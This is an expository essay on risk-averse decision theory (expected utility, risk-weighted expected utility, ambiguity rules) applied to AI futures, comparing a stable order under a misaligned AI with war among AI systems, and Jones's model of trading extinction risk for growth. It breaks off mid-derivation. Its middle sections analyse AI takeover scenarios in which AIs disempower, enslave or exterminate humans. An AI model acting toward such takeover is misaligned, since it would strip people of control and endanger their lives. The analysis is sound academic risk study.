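# Risk-averse decision theories and civilizational gambles over AI outcomes

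## Three ways of being averse to risk

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among options whose results are uncertain. Its standard rule, expected utility theory, ranks options by the average value of their outcomes, weighted by probability. Rival rules permit more caution, some by giving bad outcomes extra weight and others by marking an option down when its probabilities are unknown. Economists and philosophers developed most of these rules using bets for money. More recently they have applied them to choices that affect a whole civilization, including choices about artificial intelligence (AI).

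Suppose a society must choose between two ways of handling advanced AI. One leads to a bleak but predictable future in which people survive with little freedom or little prosperity, and not much changes. The other could lead to a far better world or to a catastrophe. Someone might prefer the first even if she agrees that the second is better on average, and she could do so for quite different reasons. She might think that as a future gets better, extra goods add less and less to its value. She might count every bit of value equally but care more about how badly things can go than about how well. Or she might distrust anyone's estimate of the odds. Decision theorists have separate rules for these reasons, and the rules can lead to different choices about the same gamble.

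### Concave utility

Under expected utility theory the agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and a probability. The expected utility of an option with n outcomes is

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

and she should choose an option for which this sum is highest. Much of the case for the rule rests on theorems about preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944: anyone whose preferences satisfy them ranks options as if by expected utility, for some utility function. The contested axiom is independence. If an agent prefers A to B, she should also prefer a lottery that gives A with some probability, and C otherwise, to a lottery that gives B with that same probability, and C otherwise.

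One way to be averse to risk is to have a concave utility function, in which each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. Take a person whose utility from money is the square root of the amount. A coin flip between $100 and nothing gives her either ten units of utility or none, so five on average, which is what a sure $25 would give her. She therefore prefers any sure amount above $25 to the coin flip, although the flip pays $50 on average. Economists often work with a family of such functions, u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), in which γ, the coefficient of constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), sets the curvature. With γ = 0, utility is linear. With γ = 0.5, it is twice the square root, which ranks options the same way as the square root itself. By convention, γ = 1 means logarithmic utility.

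An expected utility maximizer is not cautious about utility itself. She must be indifferent between a sure five units of utility and an even chance of ten or none, because only the average counts. Which good her utility function curves over therefore matters a great deal. A planner may well hold that a second doubling of income is worth less than the first. But someone who measures a future by the total happiness of all the lives in it counts the last billion lives as much as the first billion, so expected utility theory does not permit her any caution.

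The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, argues that expected utility theory fails to distinguish two kinds of people. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob gets as much pleasure from the second $50 as from the first, but he would rather be sure of $50 than risk having nothing. Both take $50 over the coin flip, and an expected utility theorist has to interpret both as having concave utility. That interpretation has strange consequences at higher stakes. It is ordinary to refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110. But Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin that an expected utility maximizer who refuses this bet at every level of wealth must also refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large, which nobody does.

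### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), gives Bob's attitude a place of its own. It adds a risk function R, which turns the probability of getting at least a given utility into a weight. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, assumes that R(0) = 0, that R(1) = 1, and that R rises continuously in between. For an option with three outcomes, ranked from worst to best so that u₁ < u₂ < u₃, the formula is

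REU = [1 − R(p₂ + p₃)]u₁ + [R(p₂ + p₃) − R(p₃)]u₂ + R(p₃)u₃

or, after rearrangement,

REU = u₁ + R(p₂ + p₃)(u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃)(u₃ − u₂).

The rearranged version starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since the agent is certain of at least that much. It then adds the step up in utility to the middle outcome and the step up from there to the best, each weighted by R(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If R(p) = p, the result is expected utility. If R is convex, as with R(p) = p², unlikely improvements count for less than their probability, and bad outcomes gain weight. Buchak's example is a gamble that pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. For someone who values money linearly, its expected utility is 2. With R(p) = p², its REU is 1.375, because the weight on the worst payment rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while the weight on the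 best falls from 0.25 to about 0.06.

Pettigrew illustrates the rule with Sheila, a birdwatcher choosing a nature reserve for a birthday trip. Each new species gives her the same pleasure as the last, so diminishing returns play no part. At the first reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At the second she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, and she thinks these equally likely. The second reserve has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49. Its REU is 100 × R(0.5), so the first reserve ranks higher whenever R(0.5) is below 0.49. This takes very little risk aversion. If R(p) = pⁿ, any n above about 1.03 is enough. At n = 1.5 the second reserve is worth about 35 certain species to her, and at n = 2 it is worth 25.

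The square-root utility function also made an even chance of $100 worth a sure $25, and the two agents agree about every gamble between some prize and nothing. They disagree when the worst outcome is more than nothing. Offered a coin flip between $100 and $200, the agent with square-root utility would accept about $146 instead, close to the average of $150, because her utility curve bends less at higher amounts. The agent with linear utility and R(p) = p² would accept $125. Her discount from the average depends on the gap between the outcomes, and being richer doesn't reduce it.

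Buchak holds that R measures neither a belief nor a desire. The cautious agent does not think bad outcomes likelier than they are, and she does not want good ones less. She has a policy about how to pursue her aims: whether to make sure of something decent or to keep open the chance of something better. On Buchak's view a rational agent may settle that policy for herself, as she settles her tastes. (For choices on behalf of other people, whose policies may differ, Buchak has proposed a separate principle.)

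### Ambiguity

Both rules need a probability for every outcome. Decision theorists use the term ambiguity for cases where nobody can supply one with confidence. Daniel Ellsberg published the classic illustration in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A player names a colour, draws a ball from an urn and wins $100 if the colour matches. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn, whether they are betting on red or black.

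The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) treats such preferences as a violation of the expected utility axioms. An expected utility maximizer who prefers the first urn when betting on red must think that the chance of drawing red from the second urn is below one half. If she also prefers the first urn when betting on black, she must think the same of black. The two chances must add up to one, so no single probability fits both preferences. A convex risk function R does not remove the contradiction, because R rises with probability and each preference still requires a chance below one half. Ambiguity aversion is therefore distinct from risk aversion, and an agent may have either without the other.

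Theorists who want to allow for it let the agent keep a set of admissible probabilities. Suppose she thinks that the chance of red in the second urn lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and give winning a utility of 1 and losing a utility of 0. Under maxmin she judges each option by its expected utility on the least favourable probability in the set:

V = min EU, taken over the admissible probabilities.

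A bet on the second urn is then worth 0.3 for either colour, against 0.5 for the first urn. Under α-maxmin she mixes the worst case with the best:

V = α × (worst EU) + (1 − α) × (best EU).

With α = 0.75 the bet is worth 0.4, and with α = 0.5 it is worth as much as a bet on the first urn. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) traces the idea of judging options by their best and worst cases back at least to the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951.

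Because maxmin and α-maxmin use only the ends of the range, a great deal depends on which probabilities the agent admits in the first place. If she admits every proportion of balls, the maxmin value of the second urn drops to zero. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a gentler rule in 2005, smooth ambiguity. The agent gives each probability model a weight μ, works out the expected utility on each model, applies a concave function φ to each result and takes the average:

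V = μ₁φ(EU₁) + μ₂φ(EU₂) + … + μₙφ(EUₙ).

If she puts equal weight on 0.3 and 0.7, and φ is the square root, the bet on the second urn is as good to her as a bet with a known chance of about 0.48. If φ is a straight line, she maximizes expected utility. The more sharply φ bends, the closer she comes to maxmin over the models she takes seriously. She can also be averse to both risk and ambiguity by calculating REU instead of expected utility on each model.

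### The Allais preferences and the sure-thing principle

The best-known evidence against expected utility as a complete account of caution needs no ambiguity. It is a pair of choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, presents them as a draw of a whole number from 1 to 100. With the prizes that Buchak uses, the four options look like this:

| Option | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
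|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer L1 to L2, since a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer L4 to L3, since L4 guarantees $1 million and L3 might leave them with nothing.

Under expected utility theory, no utility function over the prizes yields both preferences. Let $0 have utility 0, $1 million utility 1 and $5 million utility x. Then L1 beats L2 only if 0.1x > 0.11, so x must be above 1.1. L4 beats L3 only if 1 > 0.89 + 0.1x, so x must be below 1.1. Under REU with R(p) = p², any x between 1.21 and 2.99 yields both preferences. Someone who valued money linearly, with x = 5, would still choose L3 under this risk function, so the preferences here depend on both the risk function and the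 diminishing marginal utility of money. Buchak gives the general requirement as R(0.11) − R(0.1) < 1 − R(0.99), which means that raising a probability from 99% to 100% has to matter more than raising it from 10% to 11%.

Critics answer that people with these preferences are making a mistake. They point out that L1 and L2 pay the same on numbers 12 to 100, the last column of the table, as do L3 and L4, and that the two choices are otherwise identical. Under Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence in his version of the theory, if two options have the same outcomes in some event, a preference between them should depend only on their outcomes outside that event. A good argument for the principle is that only one number will come up. If it is above 11, the choice made no difference, and if it is 11 or below, the chooser faced the same prizes in both problems. According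 to *On rereading Savage* (2021), Savage first chose as most people do, and changed his preference once he saw that he had violated the principle.

Buchak accepts that REU maximizers break the principle but denies that this makes them irrational. In the choice between L3 and L4, the prize on number 1 determines whether the chooser is guaranteed a million, whereas in the choice between L1 and L2 she may leave with nothing whichever she picks. Buchak makes the same point with coin flips. An agent might accept $20 less on tails in return for $10 more on heads when heads is the worse result, but refuse the same exchange when heads is the better result. An agent with linear utility and R(0.5) = ⅓ behaves this way. Buchak compares her to someone who would take $20 from the best-off person to give $10 to the worst-off, but would not take $20 from the worst-off to give $10 to the best-off. The disagreement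 is over whether the value of a prize in one event may depend on the prizes in mutually exclusive events. Savage's argument assumes that it may not, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who cares about guarantees as such.

Rachael Briggs has pressed a further objection, about choices made in sequence. Suppose an agent with R(p) = p² and x = 2 prefers L4 to L3. Before she chooses, she is offered a small bonus, but accepting it means also learning whether the number is 11 or below. If it is, she will prefer ten chances in eleven of $5 million to a sure million, so she will take L3. If it is not, both options pay a million and she may as well take L3. She foresees that accepting the offer will leave her with L3 and the bonus, so she declines it to keep L4, even though she could have accepted it and still chosen L4.

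Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, replies that an agent who can make a plan and stick to it will take the bonus and still choose L4. An agent who cannot do this is never able to choose L4 with the bonus at any single moment. She is like two people who each choose sensibly but leave both of them worse off than they could have been. Buchak concedes that a theorist who wants agents to plan around their later preferences, and also thinks such losses are irrational, must reject REU. A civilization seems more like the agent who cannot stick to a plan, because one generation has little control over the next. A risk-averse society might then have reason to refuse free information about its own gamble, which is a real drawback of REU.

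### Regret and redescription

Some defenders of expected utility keep the Allais preferences but describe the prizes differently. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million may be worse than winning nothing on a long shot, so the two may be different outcomes with different utilities. If regret lowers the value of winning nothing in L3 by an amount d, in units where $1 million is worth 1, then L4 beats L3 whenever d is above 10x − 11. The regret must exceed the value of $1 million at x = 1.2, and nine times that value at x = 2. Sheila would need far less regret to choose the safe reserve, an amount worth just over two species.

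Regret may well explain some choices between lotteries, but it is a poor explanation of caution about a civilization's survival, because nobody is left to feel regret after an extinction. The wider strategy also has difficulties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that Savage's theorem needs preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. Once "nothing, after refusing a sure million" counts as an outcome, the agent must also rank nonsensical options, such as one that gives this outcome to someone who never had a sure million to refuse.

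Buchak's own reply is a dilemma. If theorists may divide outcomes as finely as they like and assign utilities freely, they can ascribe almost any utilities to the agent, and any probabilities at all. If they restrict themselves, they cannot assign consistent utilities. Pettigrew discussed the strategy in a blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), and later found a version that escapes the dilemma. He assigns a utility to each outcome paired with its option, based on what outcomes of that value contribute to the option's REU. Buchak grants that this is consistent, but she thinks the new numbers no longer describe anything recognizable. For example, in an option whose outcomes have ordinary utilities of 3, 5, 5 and 6, the best outcome gets a new utility of 2.4 and the worst gets 5.1. Subtracting 5 from all the ordinary utilities changes none of the agent's preferences, but the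 best outcome then gets the highest new utility.

Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raise another objection to REU. They argue that a million dollars is itself a gamble over the lives it might buy, and that REU theory has trouble recovering the Allais preferences under a full description of the final outcomes. Buchak answers them in *Replies to Commentators*, but in *No escape from Allais*, Thoma and Weisberg (2019) find technical and philosophical problems with her answers. The objection is, if anything, more pressing for civilizations, because even a "predictable" future under AI contains a great many possible histories. An expected utility maximizer can replace those histories with their average utility without changing any ranking, but an REU maximizer in general cannot.

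### Comparisons that no attitude to risk can change

Some rankings hold whatever the agent's attitude to risk or ambiguity. One option first-order stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching every level of utility, and a higher probability of reaching some level. Suppose Sheila would see 100 new species at one reserve if the migration has not started and ten if it has. That reserve dominates the one that offers 100 or none. Under REU, the weight on each step up in utility rises with the probability of reaching it, so no admissible risk function can reverse this ranking. The same holds for expected utility, which is REU with R(p) = p. Similarly, if one option is at least as good as another on every admissible probability, the ambiguity rules rank it at least as high, because its worst case, best case and smooth average are all at least as good.

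Attitudes to risk start to matter with a mean-preserving spread, which moves probability from the middle of an option towards both extremes without changing the average. For example, a sure 50 species might become an even chance of 100 or none. An agent with concave utility over a good dislikes every such spread in that good. An expected utility maximizer is indifferent to a mean-preserving spread in utility, but an agent with a strictly convex R still dislikes it.

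The gamble brings a higher chance of both a wonderful future and a catastrophe than the predictable course does. As long as the bleak future is better than the catastrophe, neither course dominates, and the choice depends on how much average value the gamble adds and how much the society would give up to avoid the wider spread of outcomes. If the bleak future is as bad as the catastrophe or worse, the gamble dominates, and no degree of risk aversion can justify the predictable course.

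## A stable AI order or a war among AI systems, judged by each rule

The choice between a bleak but predictable future and a gamble is especially hard if humans have already lost control. Suppose the most powerful AI systems are misaligned, meaning their goals conflict with human interests. In one future, a single system, or a few acting as one, runs the world and keeps humans alive but powerless. In another, AI systems with incompatible goals go to war. The war would probably kill everyone, but it might instead damage the AI systems so badly that surviving humans recover control.

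No society is likely to face exactly this choice, but policy could make one of these futures more likely. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the outcome as a race. The first powerful AI needs time to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rivals. The next AI starts later and needs time to prepare a defence. A single AI ends up in charge if the attack is ready before the defence. If the lag between the two AIs averages 60 units of time, the attack 6 and the defence 3, a single AI is almost certain to end up in charge. If the lag averages 15 and the attack 30, the probability drops to about 0.3%. In this model, narrowing the gap between the leading developers or slowing attacks makes a world of several AIs more likely, though such a world need not end in war.

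### Which future is the more variable

One argument for expecting a predictable order starts from the AI's self-interest. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers an AI that cares nothing for human welfare, has no rivals and is too strong for humans to punish. In each period it can steal everything humans produce, or it can tax them and leave enough for them to go on producing. Stealing brings in S in the first period but only s in each later one, because people who have lost everything have little reason to work. Taxing brings in T every period, where T is less than S but more than s. The AI gains more from taxing if

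δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ is its discount factor, the worth to it now of one unit that arrives a period later. For illustration, if S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI taxes whenever δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a digital system with no natural lifespan to be patient enough to do so, and to rule as a "rational autocrat".

This protects humans only while their output is worth more to the AI than the resources they use up. Thompson argues that even an AI that is better than humans at everything would leave some work to them, since its own computing power has better uses. But that doesn't show that the work would be worth the land, food and energy that keep humans alive. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which it eventually isn't. Two AI systems set themselves up as a government, and their supporters win a war against the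 humans who reject them. The survivors lead pleasant and entertaining lives. Once the economy can run without people, the rulers begin to harvest the biosphere, humans included, for materials and fuel. Nobody notices, because humans no longer have the power to investigate. The scenario is fictional, but if it is at all plausible, decades of peace under an AI order would be weak evidence that the peace would last.

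Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that AI systems might also spare humans because doing so would require little sacrifice. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a faint preference for human survival might be enough. The post still puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover at around 25%, and the expected death toll at around half of the people now alive. Rivalry adds to the danger because an AI in an uncoordinated industrial race may lose too much ground if it makes room for humans, and having more rogue AIs makes it more likely that one of them gains from killing people on a massive scale.

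Other writers think rivalry among AIs would help humans. Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, argues that under a single AI, human survival depends on that AI's whim. With several, one may block another's attempt at extermination because human extinction would benefit its rival. Humans may also have time to rebuild their strength in secret while the AIs are busy with each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively favour several AIs too. In their example, each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity's fate depends on a single draw. In a large population, about a tenth of the AIs will be on humanity's side. With 50 AIs and independent draws, the chance that none shares humanity's values is about 0.5%. But developers who copy each other's methods would produce AIs with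 similar faults, so the draws may be far from independent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of long wars between AIs, and that if such wars are likely enough, the single draw might be safer.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) likewise describes the single AI as the all-or-nothing bet. A world of many AIs lets developers learn from their mistakes and try again, but competition may gradually erode whatever concern for humans the AIs started with. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls the choice a dilemma because the interactions of several AIs are very hard to predict, while a single AI would have absolute power over humanity.

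These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because most of them compare one AI with many before anyone knows what goals the AIs will have. At that stage, outcomes under a single AI are probably more variable. The comparison between an order and a war starts later, and assumes that the ruling AI is misaligned but keeps humans alive. The order looks predictable because the first assumption rules out the best outcomes and the second rules out many of the worst.

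The war may have less upside than Wu suggests. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, remark in a footnote that a lasting balance of power among several AIs is also bad for human power and access to resources. If so, rivalry alone would not return control to humans. They also think that one AI may eventually dominate the rest, as small differences in intelligence grow through self-improvement and greater computing power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the similar point that humans can be permanently disempowered under one AI or under many that compete. War is a gamble worth considering only if there is some chance that the AIs destroy each other's power and leave enough people alive to use the opportunity, and none of these works estimates that chance.

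### A base case

The values and probabilities from here on are illustrations, not estimates. Let a flourishing future be worth 100, the AI order 10 and extinction 0. Suppose the order is certain to last, while the war has a 0.15 probability of letting humans recover control and flourish, and otherwise kills everyone. These values are amounts of some good, perhaps freedom and prosperity combined, and a cautious agent may or may not think this good has diminishing returns.

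| Rule | Order | War | Chance of recovery above which war ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10 | 15 | 0.10 |
| Expected utility with square-root utility | 3.16 | 1.5 | 0.316 |
| REU with R(p) = p² | 10 | 2.25 | 0.316 |

Someone who maximizes expected value chooses the war. The two cautious agents choose the stable order by a wide margin, because either would prefer any certain future worth more than 2.25 to the war.

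They share a threshold because the war, like the coin flip between $100 and nothing, has only two possible outcomes and the worse one is worth zero. If q is the chance of recovery, war is better with square-root utility when q × √100 > √10, and better under REU with R(p) = p² when q² × 100 > 10. Squaring both sides of the first inequality gives the second. Two agents also share a threshold whenever one has utility vᵃ and the other uses REU with R(p) = p¹ᐟᵃ.

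Neither agent has to be very cautious to choose the order. A CRRA coefficient above 0.18 is enough for one, and a risk function R(p) = pⁿ with n above 1.21 is enough for the other. An agent with a CRRA coefficient of 1 or more refuses the war unless recovery is certain, because her utility falls without limit as value approaches zero. Her refusal depends as much on setting the value of extinction at 0 as on her caution. If extinction were worth 1, an agent with logarithmic utility (a coefficient of 1) would accept the war at any chance of recovery above 0.5.

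The certainty that the order will spare humans matters more than the exact degree of caution. If the order spares humans with a known probability k and otherwise exterminates them, the shared threshold becomes 0.316 × k. With k at 0.75, in line with Redwood Research's estimate of extinction after a takeover, the threshold is 0.237, so both agents still prefer the order to a war with a 0.15 chance of recovery. If k is below about 0.47, both prefer the war.

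Growiec and Prettner expect that one AI may come to dominate, so the war might instead end with a victor that sets up its own order. Suppose war leads to recovery with probability 0.15, to a new order with probability 0.6 and to extinction with probability 0.25. The agent with square-root utility now chooses war, which gives her 3.40 against 3.16 for the original order. The REU maximizer still chooses the original order, because its REU is 10 and war's is only 7.65. The square-root agent weights the new order's utility by its full probability of 0.6. The REU maximizer cares more about losing the guarantee of at least 10, because she gives a 0.75 chance of doing that well a weight of only 0.56.

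### When humanity will probably flourish anyway

In Variant 1 the disagreement is reversed. Suppose that a society must choose before it learns whether its AI systems are misaligned. With probability 0.9 they are not, and humanity flourishes whatever the society chose. Its choice leads to the order or the war only if the systems are misaligned. Choosing the order therefore gives a 0.9 chance of flourishing and a 0.1 chance of the order, while choosing war gives a 0.915 chance of flourishing and a 0.085 chance of extinction.

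The agent with square-root utility still chooses the order, which gives her 9.32 against 9.15. This follows from the independence axiom. The 0.9 chance of flourishing adds the same nine units of utility to both options, so she is left comparing 3.16 with 1.5 as before, with both numbers multiplied by 0.1. But the REU maximizer with R(p) = p² switches to war:

order: 10 + 0.9² × 90 = 82.9

war: 0.915² × 100 = 83.7

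She switches to war because it now lowers the weight on getting at least 10 by less, and raises the weight on flourishing by more, than it did in the base case. There, war cut the weight on getting at least 10 from 1 to about 0.02 and gave flourishing a weight of only 0.02. Now it cuts the weight on getting at least 10 from 1 to 0.837 and raises the weight on flourishing from 0.81 to 0.837. The step from extinction to the order is worth 10 and the step from the order to flourishing is worth 90, so she loses about 1.6 and gains about 2.5 by choosing war.

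The function p² is nearly a straight line between 0.9 and 1, so in this range she behaves almost like someone who maximizes expected value. Her threshold for war falls from 0.316 to 0.105, close to the 0.10 threshold under expected value. If the war has a 15% chance of success, she chooses it whenever the background chance of flourishing is above about 0.44. At a background chance of 0.9, she would still choose this war with the more cautious risk function R(p) = p⁹, but not with p¹⁰.

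The more confident this society is that its AI will turn out well, the more willing it is to plan for a war in case it doesn't. But if it learnt that its AI systems were misaligned, it would face the base case again and prefer the stable order, so it would want to abandon the plan just when it was due to take effect. Briggs raised this kind of conflict between a plan and later preferences as an objection to REU. Somebody would have to decide whether the plan still stands after the society learns of the misalignment.

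### When nobody knows the probabilities

Both cautious agents have so far relied on a known chance of recovery, which Variant 2 removes. Nobody has observed a war between superhuman AI systems, so this variant assumes a range of admissible probabilities of recovery, from 0.05 to 0.40. If the agent values outcomes linearly, the war's expected value lies between 5 and 40, while the order is still worth 10 for certain. Under maxmin, the agent compares the order with the war's lowest expected value and chooses the order, 10 against 5. She would choose war if the lowest admissible probability were above 0.10, regardless of the highest.

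Under α-maxmin the war is worth 5α + 40(1 − α), or 40 − 35α, which exceeds 10 whenever α is below 0.857. An agent could put 80% of the weight on the worst case and still choose war, because the best case is so much better than the order. The smooth ambiguity rule can also favour war. If the agent considers only the two ends of the range and weights them equally, war is as good as a certain 18.3 when φ is the square root, and as good as 14.1 when φ is the logarithm. War falls below the order only with a more sharply curved function, such as φ(x) = −1/x, which makes it worth 8.9. So only agents close to pure maxmin choose the order here, whereas a mild aversion to risk was enough in the base case.

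These comparisons also treat the order as free of ambiguity, which is hard to defend. Redwood Research's estimate implies a 75% chance that humanity escapes extinction after a takeover. A reader who replied to the post put the chance that the AIs would care about humans even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. By the post's own reasoning, AIs with no motive to spare humans would kill them, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. If the order's chance of sparing humans could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, then at worst the order is worth 1 and war is worth 5, so an agent using maxmin chooses war. For the order to win under maxmin, its chance of sparing humans would have to be at least 0.5 even on the most pessimistic admissible view.

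The reversal comes entirely from the wider range for the order. It does not depend on pure maxmin, because war also has the higher best-case value, 40 against 9 for the order, and so wins under α-maxmin for every α. Adding risk aversion does not change the ranking either. With the least favourable probabilities, an agent with square-root utility gets 0.5 from war and 0.32 from the order. With R(p) = p², the figures are 0.25 and 0.1.

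War is not better on every admissible view, however. If AI rulers would spare humans with probability 0.9 but a war would succeed with probability only 0.05, the order scores 9 and war scores 5. Maxmin does not compare the options on this view because it evaluates each at its own worst case, and the order's worst case is that the AIs are merciless. Someone who thinks that AIs would probably be tolerant rulers but very destructive enemies has a good reason to reject maxmin's ranking here. She could instead use the smooth rule and give most of the weight to models on which both are true.

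### When the order is worse than extinction

Variant 3 changes the values of the outcomes, making the order worth −10 for certain. Humans under the order might live so badly that extinction would be better. In Wu's worst scenario, the AIs enslave people while those people are useful and probably treat them cruelly. Thompson accepts that an AI with a lasting interest in human output might enslave people, but argues that a patient one would avoid cruelty that lowers production.

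The war would then dominate the order if extinction were its worst possible outcome, but it may have worse ones. A post by Redwood Research mentions that one AI might harm humans as a threat against another party, which could lead to outcomes worse than death, though the post treats such motives as unlikely. Suppose the war leads to extinction with probability 0.95 and to a future worth −100 with probability 0.05, with no chance that humans recover.

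Square-root utility cannot be used here, because negative numbers have no real square root. The function u(v) = 1 − exp(−0.02v) is also concave and gives extinction a utility of zero. It too would favour the order in the base case.

| Rule | Order | War | Chance of the −100 future below which war ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | −10 | −5 | 0.100 |
| REU with R(p) = p² | −10 | −9.75 | 0.051 |
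| REU with R(p) = p³ | −10 | −14.3 | 0.035 |
| Expected utility with exponential utility | −0.221 | −0.319 | 0.035 |

With R(p) = p², the agent is risk-averse but still narrowly chooses war, accepting near-certain extinction. With p³ she chooses the order, and the switch occurs at an exponent of only 2.05. The two agents differ only in how heavily they weigh the 5% chance of the worst outcome: its weight is 0.0975 with p² and 0.143 with p³. With exponential utility the weight remains 0.05, but −100 becomes about 29 times as bad as −10 instead of ten times. Again, a milder version of the function would favour war: with a coefficient of 0.013 instead of 0.02, she would choose it over the order.

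The two kinds of caution lead to different choices again if we restore some hope of recovery. Suppose the war leads to flourishing with probability 0.15, to extinction with probability 0.80 and to the −100 future with probability 0.05. The agent with exponential utility now chooses war, which has an expected utility of −0.190, against −0.221 for the stable order. The agent with R(p) = p³ still chooses the stable order, because she gives a 0.15 chance of flourishing a weight of only about 0.003. Her REU for the war rises from −14.3 to −13.9, still well below the stable order's −10.

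The result in this variant depends on assigning the risk of a −100 future to the war. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* associates such a future with the single ruler instead, since a misaligned AI in sole control might kill everyone or, worse, create suffering on a vast scale. In the base case, the order is worth 10 and the war has a 0.15 chance of recovery. If the order also has a 5% chance of turning into a future worth −100, its expected value falls from 10 to 4.5. With R(p) = p², its REU falls to −0.7, below the war's 2.25. With p³, it falls to −5.7, against 0.3 for the war, and the agent with exponential utility also chooses war. All three cautious agents chose the order when it was certain to be worth 10, so a 5% chance of a −100 future is enough to reverse their choice.

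## How much extinction risk an economic planner would accept for faster growth

The choice between a stable AI order and a war rested on made-up values for each future, and changing those values changed the rankings. Economists can tie such values to evidence, because people trade money against small risks of death, such as by taking a dangerous job for higher pay. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) uses this kind of evidence to ask how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his model, the predictable course is ordinary growth in a rich country, which is far from bleak. The gamble is an AI that either makes everyone much richer or kills everyone. A benevolent planner decides whether to take it by adding up the expected utility of everyone alive now and later.

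### The value of a year of life

Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, and economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. Jones takes $10 million as typical for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, which comes to about $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. In symbols,

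v(c) = u(c) / [u′(c) × c] = 6

where u(c) is the utility of living for a year at consumption c, and u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. Dividing by u′(c) turns utility into dollars, and dividing by c turns dollars into years of consumption.

The standard CRRA function needs an extra term to fit this number. Jones gives death a utility of zero, but when γ is above 1 the standard function is negative at every level of consumption, so everyone would be better off dead. He therefore adds a constant, ū:

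u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

The constant ū determines how much better it is to be alive than dead, and has no effect on choices between levels of consumption. If today's consumption counts as 1, γ is 2 and ū is 7, the function becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c, and a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

On this function a year of life today has a utility of 6. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5 and a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, but no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. A year of infinite wealth is thus worth only as much as 14 months of ordinary life. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1) there is no such ceiling, because every doubling adds the same amount. For any γ above 1, the most that wealth can add to current utility, as a fraction of it, is

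1 / [(γ − 1) × v(c)]

which is one sixth at γ = 2 and one twelfth at γ = 3. At γ = 1.01 the ceiling still exists, but it stands at 106, against a current utility of 6. Whether utility has a ceiling therefore matters less than how close people already are to it.

### Running a dangerous AI for a limited time

In the simpler of Jones's two models, the planner can switch on an AI that raises consumption by a rate g each year, at a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. She chooses how long to run it. One more year of AI adds g to consumption, measured as a fraction of current consumption, and costs a probability δ of losing lives worth v(c) per year. She should therefore stop when

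v(c) = g/δ.

Suppose g is 10% and δ is 1%, so the planner stops the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With logarithmic utility, v(c) rises so slowly that consumption must grow about 55-fold before she stops, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. With γ = 2, v(c) reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. With γ = 3, she runs the AI for only 2.4 years. If δ is 2%, the threshold falls to 5, below the current value of 6, so she never switches the AI on at any of these values of γ. Jones says he made up both figures for δ, and under logarithmic utility the choice between them determines whether she runs the AI for 40 years or not at all.

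The 40-year figure also depends on assuming no growth once the AI is off. Suppose instead that growth and risk arrive year by year, and that ordinary growth of 2% resumes when the planner stops. AI then adds only eight percentage points of growth, and extinction destroys a future that would have become richer anyway. With logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 2%, she runs the AI for ten years instead of 40. With a discount rate of 1% she doesn't run it at all, and with γ = 2 she doesn't run it at either rate. Any case for taking the risk has to compare AI with the growth that would happen without it.

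### A single risk taken at the start

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth from the beginning. The planner now decides once whether to adopt AI. If she does, everyone dies immediately with probability δ, and otherwise growth is faster for ever. Her risk cutoff is the highest δ at which she would still adopt:

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

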